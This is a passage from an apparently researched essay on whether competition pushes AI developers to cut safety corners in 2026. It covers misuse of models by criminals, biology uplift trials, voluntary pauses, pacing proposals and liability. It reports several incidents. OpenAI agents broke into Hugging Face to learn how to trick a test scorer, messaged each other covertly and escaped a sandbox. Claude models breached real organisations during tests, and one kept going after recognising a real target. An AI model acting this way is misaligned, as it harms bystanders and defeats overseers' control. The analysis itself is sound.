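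Outsiders would bear an even larger share of the loss from a biological disaster. If a pandemic cost $10 trillion, a developer worth $1 trillion could lose at most a tenth of that, whatever a court ordered it to pay.

### Criminals and spies who use the models

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It described the operation two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached some of them. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The attackers had posed as a security company doing legitimate tests.

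Less skilled people were using the models too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large-scale extortion operation and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% had used AI to write malware or similar tools. That figure covers only the attackers Anthropic caught, who may be less careful than the ones it missed.

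The September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest picture of who gets hurt. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, among them these:

| Attackers | What they reached | Whose information it was |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian espionage group | More than 300,000 national identity records | People in a North African country |
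| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Systems holding tens of millions of passenger records | An airline's passengers |
| The same network | Millions of payment card records | People whose data a technology provider held |
| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Bulk personal data on students | An education company's students |
| One French-speaking activist | About 140,000 records, including political opinions | Users of a campaign platform |

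Most of these people probably had no dealings with Anthropic and no way of knowing that its models were involved. The Chinese-speaking operators also ran an automated search for flaws in network equipment, which found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in one month. The manufacturers will have to find and repair those flaws, and their customers are exposed until they do. Some of Anthropic's own customers did bear a cost, because several attackers stole their access to Claude and ran attacks at their expense.

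Anthropic attributes these cases to people who disguised what they were doing and evaded its restrictions. It doesn't mention haste or competition. Only one of the cases involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and in that case somebody used Claude's answers to train another model. Anthropic points to the extra safeguards on Mythos, though newer models have also had less time to attract attackers.

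It's hard to say how much of the harm would have happened without Claude. Anthropic judges that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people. According to a summary of the report in CyberScoop, an online computer security publication, AI had removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. But some of the attackers also used other models. If those models would have worked nearly as well, withholding Claude would have protected few of the victims.

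Nearly all of these details also come from Anthropic. A developer that looks for misuse and publishes what it finds will appear to have more of it than one that doesn't look, so we can't infer from these cases whose models criminals use most.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026 developers were also responsible for attacks that no customer had requested. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, during a test of how well they could find and exploit software weaknesses. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew whose agents they were, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign that the attackers had tampered with its public models and datasets. Its staff worked around the clock to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it advised users to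 replace their access tokens as a precaution.

OpenAI gave its explanation on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and with plenty of computing time, some tried increasingly risky ways to cheat. They also found unauthorised ways to communicate and took on goals from one another.

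METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, independently examined the agents' records. Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest ones. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to get past, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

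OpenAI also blames the lack of monitoring during these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI instead learned about the breach a week afterwards. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

OpenAI had seen warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. By 8 July it had rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. The people handling the incident didn't understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

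The closest thing to a sign of haste in the account is that OpenAI resumed within three days. OpenAI doesn't say why it resumed so soon or mention rivals as a cause, and staff who believed they had fixed an ordinary fault would have seen little reason to wait. The independent investigation can't settle whether OpenAI rushed, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excludes the warning in May and the start of the response in July, where one would look for evidence of haste.

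### Three organisations that Anthropic's models attacked

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, going back to April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

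The most serious harm was at a company that happened to share its name with a fictional target in the test. Claude obtained credentials there and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another test, a Claude model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. One of those systems belonged to a security company unconnected with the test, and Claude used credentials taken from it to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining case, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

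Anthropic says the cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Both had thought the test machines were cut off from the internet, and Claude was told so in its instructions. Claude therefore treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise, although one of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic says several precautions might have prevented the attacks, such as checking the machines' connections beforehand and watching the logs during the tests.

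A company might skip precautions like these because it was in a hurry, or because it had never had such an accident and didn't see the need for them. Anthropic mentions neither haste nor competition, and a misconfigured test doesn't prove that a race was responsible, since a company with no competitors could also misunderstand its suppliers. To show that this was a safety shortcut, we would need something like a record of a manager refusing staff requests for better isolation because of the release schedule.

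The attacks happened during safety tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic were running to find out how dangerous their models were so that they could decide what protections to add. A developer that had dropped the tests to save time would have had no such accident. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that developers test too little, and better evidence that their security had fallen behind their models' abilities, whatever the reason.

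OpenAI says its security work since the attack has come at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". That makes it plausible that competition discouraged such work earlier, but the published accounts don't show that it did.

### How much of the loss the developers bore

Attacks by their own agents harmed the developers more than misuse by their customers did. OpenAI delayed training, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) says that Anthropic's incidents led it to halt training temporarily. Both companies also got bad publicity. When a criminal uses Claude to rob an airline's passengers, Anthropic bans the accounts involved and improves its filters, but it doesn't usually stop work on its next model.

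Much of that cost depended on the attacks being discovered. Anthropic's models had been breaking into real systems since April, and neither Anthropic nor, as far as is known, the victims had noticed. If nobody had looked, the victims would have borne the whole loss.

Rivalry may have encouraged disclosure in this case. OpenAI, which Fortune (2026) called Anthropic's "bitter rival", disclosed its incidents first, and that prompted Anthropic to look for its own. Anthropic's post also listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and most of the differences were flattering to Anthropic. A company has a commercial reason to publish if it expects to compare well with a rival, but a reason to keep quiet if it expects to compare badly, so it would be unwise to rely on competition to bring incidents to light. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish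 an industry pattern.

The damage in these cases was limited, but similar accidents with more capable models could be much worse. OpenAI said in its August account that models in its Astra class might have cyber capabilities at the Critical level, the higher of the two danger levels in its safety framework. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

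There is no comparable list of biological attacks, so researchers have tried to measure directly how much AI helps people make biological weapons. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). But answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it, and the practical work may be what stops most people from making a weapon.

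Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters turned off. The judges didn't know which group each participant was in.

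| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate that the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Success rate that outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Participants who completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Participants who succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The work was far harder for novices than expected, with or without AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills best by watching someone else. The models often gave wrong answers on the task of analysing genetic sequences, and novices may not have been able to tell.

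So few people completed the sequence that if AI had doubled the odds of doing so, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimate that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the tasks, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

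Mid-2025 models seem to have given novices modest help with laboratory work. If so, a developer that left its biological safeguards weak at the time probably didn't add much to the danger from novices.

The result doesn't show how much risk later models pose, because they are more capable and may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. Later users may also be better at getting useful answers than the participants, who had only four hours of training. But the trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, supplied the materials and split the work into separate tasks. Someone acting alone would have to manage all of that first. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case.

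A second study suggests that AI helps much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who could use AI with novices who could only search the internet. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the study, reports that the novices with AI consistently did better, and outperformed trained experts on several sets of tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that AI could by then supply much of the knowledge a novice lacked, but not the practical skill.

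Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, partly because such trials can't keep up with new releases. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, and the results appeared six months after it ended.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made people five times as likely to succeed. A fivefold effect is well above anything the first trial's results suggest. The forecasters' estimate is a judgement, and they had expected the first trial to find a much larger effect than it did.

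### Newer models in the hands of trained scientists

A developer also has to consider how much a model could help someone who, unlike a novice, already has the training and the laboratory. Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the threshold at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says the evidence for its current models is no longer certain and it can't give the same assurance. It therefore released Claude Fable 5 with filters that block a wide range of biological questions, including many with legitimate uses.

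This admission of uncertainty is weaker than a finding that the models are dangerous, but it means that a developer that could once rely on a clear test result now has to decide how much protection to put in place without one. A company under pressure from rivals may find it easy to interpret the uncertainty in its own favour. Anthropic says that it chose to be cautious instead.

Its September report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Some of the scientists worked at state-supported institutions, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. The same research could lead to vaccines and medicines. Claude's help ranged from editing to planning experiments, and in one case it drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity associated with institutions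 of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases show that trained people with access to laboratories want these models badly enough to hide who they are, which a trial with undergraduates couldn't have revealed. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat made worse by Claude. They also don't establish how much faster the research went, since nobody ran a comparison without AI.

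### The least protected model that is good enough

Competition can discourage developers from adding safeguards against these risks, because filters take computing power and staff and turn away some honest customers. Hugging Face was one such customer while it was still responding to the attack. Its investigators had to give an AI model large amounts of real attack data to work out what the agents had done. The commercial models they tried first refused, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. It said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but the developers of those models still lost the work.

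Malicious users can switch in the same way. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a company resold access to AI models to life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Its developer treated Claude's refusals as a nuisance to his customers and changed the service so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other AI developers.

What protects the public, then, is mainly the weakest set of safeguards on any model that is good enough for the job. Suppose there are four models, of which three are capable of helping with a particular attack:

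| Model | Capable enough? | Harmful requests it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 99% |
| B | Yes | 90% |
| C | Yes | 40% |
| D | Not yet | 0% |

If an attacker tries A, B and C once each, and each refuses or complies independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 36%. If the developer of A raises A's refusal rate to 99.9%, the chance is still about 36%. If the developer of C raises C's refusal rate to 90%, the chance rises to 80%. Once D becomes capable enough, the chance that all four refuse is zero, whatever the refusal rates of the other three.

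A's developer therefore pays for improvements that do the public almost no good. C's developer could do the most good but has little reason to act, because it gains the honest customers whom A and B refuse, and outsiders bear most of the harm from the dishonest ones. Even a developer that cares only about safety might conclude that stricter filters aren't worth the lost customers. OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals rests on the same reasoning, which here applies to a whole market.

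The example exaggerates in some respects. Attackers don't know every model, switching takes effort, and some of them will give up or get caught. Models also differ in quality, which is presumably why the scientists and criminals in Anthropic's report went to a lot of trouble to reach Claude when they could have used something less protected. In another of the biological cases, Anthropic's filters confined a researcher to its oldest and weakest models. Anthropic estimated that the help he got was mostly clerical, and much less than a newer model could have given him. Strict safeguards on the best model are therefore useful while the alternatives are clearly worse.

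They have that value for a limited time. OpenAI expects that many other developers' models, including open-weight ones, will soon be about as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. Software makers can use the protected models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. If less careful developers are about nine months behind, the public has about that long to prepare. A leader that speeds up doesn't necessarily lengthen that period, because its followers may speed up too, and unprotected models then arrive sooner.

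Competition hasn't stopped the leading developers from adding safeguards. Anthropic tightened its biological filters and OpenAI extended its monitoring in a year when the two were competing hard. But they correspond to A and B in the example, and neither can do much about C or D by improving its own model.

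## The pauses and delayed releases of 2026

In its strongest form, the claim about the Moloch trap is that no developer can slow down alone. If one tried, its rivals would take its customers and investors, and it would have to speed up again or drop out. The second half of 2026 offers a test, because several developers held back models or training without any agreement that bound their rivals to do the same:

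| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Security and alignment, after its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models had broken into real systems during tests |
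| 1 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities, except for a few testers | Open-ended | Capability at the Critical level |
| By 15 September | Meta | Launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards | An agent had got around limits on internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
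| 30 September | Google | Wider access to Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Unclear |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Protection against theft, and alignment |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of some advanced models | Until they meet its standards | Safeguards not yet strong enough |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of new models to build their successors | 14 days, as an experiment | Time to examine each model first |

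Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. A training environment is a set of these tasks and the computer system where the model attempts them.

OpenAI's August halt followed directly from an accident. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off system meant to contain it. The halt lasted two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted its largest run on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later, so customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown.

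The September pause covered much more. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In OpenAI's 30 November post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman acknowledged that the September pause had hurt the company competitively. The post gives no figure for that harm and no length for the pause.

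Google's limit on Gemini 4 Argon, reported by Business Today and 9to5Google, is the hardest entry to interpret. A developer may open a new model to a few customers first because it is worried about misuse, but also because it wants to find faults or lacks the chips to serve everyone.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

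He had seen little point in a slowdown when others proposed one in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. Now they could learn a great deal, and he thought that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. By pacing he did not mean a halt to training, only enough time to make models safe and for outsiders to confirm it. His plan had three steps:

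1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Banking has a precedent, in supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
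3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders see whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need that visibility before they can rely on one another. Slowing down comes only in the second and third steps, and Amodei argued for doing it jointly because developers would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

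Sam Altman of OpenAI had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals at a staff meeting, which was reported the day before Amodei's essay appeared, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. He now agreed with Amodei in public and promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that "Dario is right", as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. But he later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. People inside Anthropic and OpenAI later made a similar suggestion, to keep the most advanced models internal. Neither measure would necessarily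 slow the race.

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support for a slowdown, while President Trump rejected one. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need one. He pointed to Meta's own delay of Muse, which suggests he thought each developer could decide for itself when to wait.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and noted that the White House accord of September advocated similar steps across the industry. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise of embedded evaluators but argues that developers are giving them less access than employees have, to protect trade secrets.

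For a separate review, Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data and interviews with staff so that they could estimate how fast Anthropic's work was speeding up, then removed a good deal from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the explanation by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to go faster. The record contains few other cases of an insider naming competition as a reason for telling the public less about safety. His second reason would also persuade a company with no interest in profit, as long as it had rivals.

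OpenAI met the same difficulty when it tried to give the industry a common measure of progress. On 30 November it published its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledged that developers' scores are hard to compare and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A rival could therefore improve its models without improving its score.

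### What rivals did in the following weeks

Developers mostly kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, within a week of news that OpenAI had paused. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

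Anthropic overtook OpenAI on one measure, the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. On 7 September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 points. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. This lead was not a penalty for OpenAI's September pause, because Opus 5.5 came out before the pause became public, and Anthropic must have trained it earlier still.

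Meanwhile, OpenAI was gaining customers. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had risen tenfold since early August. That period includes the two-week halt. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, a third of the previous quarter's rate. If the August halt hurt OpenAI's business, the launch of Astra more than made up for it.

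These figures can't show whether a delay in training loses a developer customers, because the delay affects customers only later. A developer that starts training a model in January instead of November will probably also finish it later, and any customers it loses will leave in 2027. In early December 2026, it was too early to tell whether developers that slow down lose customers to rivals.

There is also little sign that one developer slowed because another had. Anthropic's training delay came two months after OpenAI's pause, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic described its decision as independent of any security incident. OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Rivals have little reason to match a short pause they can't verify, even if they would prefer a joint slowdown.

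METR's review shows that the call for pacing had little effect by the autumn. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and that the pace could increase further by default. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell buyers what could hurt its business, and buyers can sue if it misleads them. Lawyers put nearly every imaginable risk into a prospectus, so the mention of a danger proves little. The prospectus's account of how Anthropic makes money deserves more weight.

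The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, based on Reuters' review of a draft, reports that Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer use and revenue, and that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Anthropic also said that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. It didn't disclose what it spends on safety, but it had said in a separate post that safety accounted for 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July.

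The theorists assumed that safety work takes resources that could speed up development, and that speed brings a reward. Anthropic has now told investors that both are true of its own business, but not how large either effect is.

Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. On his reading, the company will bring in evaluators on its own but leaves the rest of pacing to the industry as a whole. Its central business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. Amodei gave this same process as his first reason for slowing down. If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, Anthropic comes close to describing a Moloch trap, because it considers the process dangerous at its current speed but necessary for staying in business.

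The company can still afford to delay a release. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, a six-week delay would cost about $1.5 billion, or a little over 1% of that cash. The cost would be higher if customers left during the delay and never came back. Outside shareholders also can't easily force the founders to hurry. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board.

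This is what Alexander's later essay calls slack. It is limited, though, because Mowshowitz also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Anthropic can pay for those only if its revenue keeps growing, so it could withstand a delay of weeks far more easily than one of years.

### Why the developers slowed down

Technical failure explains OpenAI's decisions fairly well. Few businesses want an agent that does things they haven't authorised, so a developer that cared only about profit might also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The same goes for training runs in which agents escape, since the developer has to clean up afterwards. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, and a company that can't serve its existing customers loses less by delaying its next launch.

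Self-interest could also explain part of Anthropic's training delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to improve alignment and protect its model weights (the trained parameters). It was building highly restricted computing clusters and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues. The weights are among its most valuable property, which any company would guard. But protecting them also benefits the public, because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards.

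Fear of lawsuits and regulation probably mattered as well. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that a serious incident at any developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" against them all. By then, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all reported models that did unplanned or forbidden things in tests. If developers expect to pay for such accidents, the harm is no longer wholly an externality, and they have a financial reason to be careful. Fear of regulation is a weaker explanation for Amodei, since he was asking Congress for binding rules, though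 a company may prefer rules it helped to write.

Many people suspected a publicity campaign. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reports that within two weeks around the start of June, both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous, but points out that the call to slow down came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader keeps its position if everyone slows by the same amount, and a product may impress investors if its maker thinks it could threaten the world.

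That suspicion fits the September essay better than the November delay. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* notes that the delay became public two weeks after the listing. By then the company had already sold the shares. But it may not have saved the bad news until it had the money, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) found a delay of more than a month, quite possibly the same one, in the prospectus. Anthropic said there that the delay might slow its progress against competitors and hurt revenue. Mowshowitz even thinks the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, which would be a strange choice if those sacrifices were meant to sell shares.

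Concern for safety is consistent with all of this but hard to separate from other motives. The November delay is the best evidence for it. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay, and the company was moving more than 100 additional technical employees, including some senior team leaders, to safety and security. A developer seeking only publicity wouldn't need to take engineers off product work. Still, outsiders can't rule out that the training run would have been delayed anyway, for example because the chips weren't ready.

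### Six weeks against a year or two

OpenAI halted some of its most important work twice in 2026 and Anthropic postponed its next model, both without any promise that others would do the same, and both were still among the leading developers that autumn. The claim that no developer can slow down alone is therefore false if taken literally. Both companies had at least several weeks to spare, which makes it harder for developers to argue that their rivals leave them no time for a few more weeks of testing.

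A weaker claim still holds, that competition makes developers slow down less than they themselves think wise. Some of the best evidence for it comes from the day Anthropic announced its delay. The company will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop a more powerful one, but IANS reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic is therefore trying alone roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Competition may not explain the whole gap, because the 14-day wait is a trial and Amodei may expect legislators to bargain his figure down.

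The delay was also short compared with the gaps between competitors. Mathur reports that Amodei thinks the leading American developers are often a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. A developer with that lead would fall far behind if it waited alone for even one year of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants for alignment research, and no developer has offered to do that.

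The six-week pause also fell far short of pacing. If Anthropic works twice as fast as it did a year ago, it now does as much in a year as it would have done in 104 weeks at the old speed. A complete stop for six weeks would have reduced that only to 92 weeks, and smaller research projects continued during the pause.

OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence against the trap, because they came when the company had unusually little to lose by slowing down. In the example of two developers and one safety check, a further loss of 15 in reputation was enough to make a developer run the check, provided its rival did too. Just after a scandal, the penalty for another accident may be that large. Once the public loses interest and the penalty drops below 10, skipping the check becomes the better choice again. So even a sincere pause after a public incident may be a poor guide to what the same company will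 do in a year without one.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, since the company says no incident prompted it. Amodei has also promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. OpenAI or Google may have a newer model on sale by then, in which case each further week of waiting would cost Anthropic more than each of the first six did.

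## Rules meant to bind all developers

Anthropic would risk much less by waiting if OpenAI and Google had to wait too. Lawmakers could bring that about by forbidding shortcuts or by making developers pay for the harm their shortcuts cause. Developers could also promise one another to hold back, if competition law allowed it. By early December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had passed binding rules, but most other measures were still promises or proposals.

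### Making developers pay for the harm

In the example of two developers and one safety check, if a court made a developer that skipped the check alone pay for the outsiders' loss of 20, that developer would get 40 instead of 60. Each developer would then be 10 better off checking, whatever the other did, so neither would have to trust the other. The court wouldn't need to know how to test a model, because each developer could work out for itself the cheapest way to avoid the harm.

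In the example, a developer gains 10 by skipping the check, so it has no reason to skip if it expects to pay more than 10 in compensation, which is half the outsiders' loss. But if victims can prove their case only one time in four, the developer expects to pay only 5 even when courts award full compensation, and it skips the check again. Courts would have to award more than twice the damage to deter it.

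Victims would often struggle to prove their case. If criminals locked up a hospital's records, the hospital would have to find out which model they used. It would then have to show that they couldn't have done it with another model, and that the check the developer skipped would have made a difference. Some of the attackers that Anthropic caught had used other companies' models too. Proof is easier when a developer's own agents do the damage, as at Hugging Face, because the developer has records of what the agents did.

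A developer can also run out of money. Suppose it can pay claims of up to 500. The outsiders' expected loss of 20 might come from a fairly likely small accident or from an unlikely large one:

| Accident | Expected payment | Gain from skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a loss of 200 | 20 | −10 |
| 2% chance of a loss of 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 1% chance of a loss of 2,000 | 5 | 5 |

Liability is least effective against rare disasters, the kind most of the theorists worry about. Compulsory insurance would cover somewhat larger losses, and so would Tan's proposal that developers put up money in advance. But no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, and the courts that would order payment might not survive one.

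A White House task force is considering whether and how current liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

Australia may go further. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and the government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a government review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it had developed caused harm and it hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. The government has so far agreed only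 to consider changing the criminal law.

If courts defined reasonable steps by what other developers do, developers who all skipped the same check could escape punishment by pointing to one another. The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched with AI companies on 4 December, have a similar gap. They call on developers and the businesses that deploy AI to share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that they were not designed to shape regulation.

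### Minimum standards and audits

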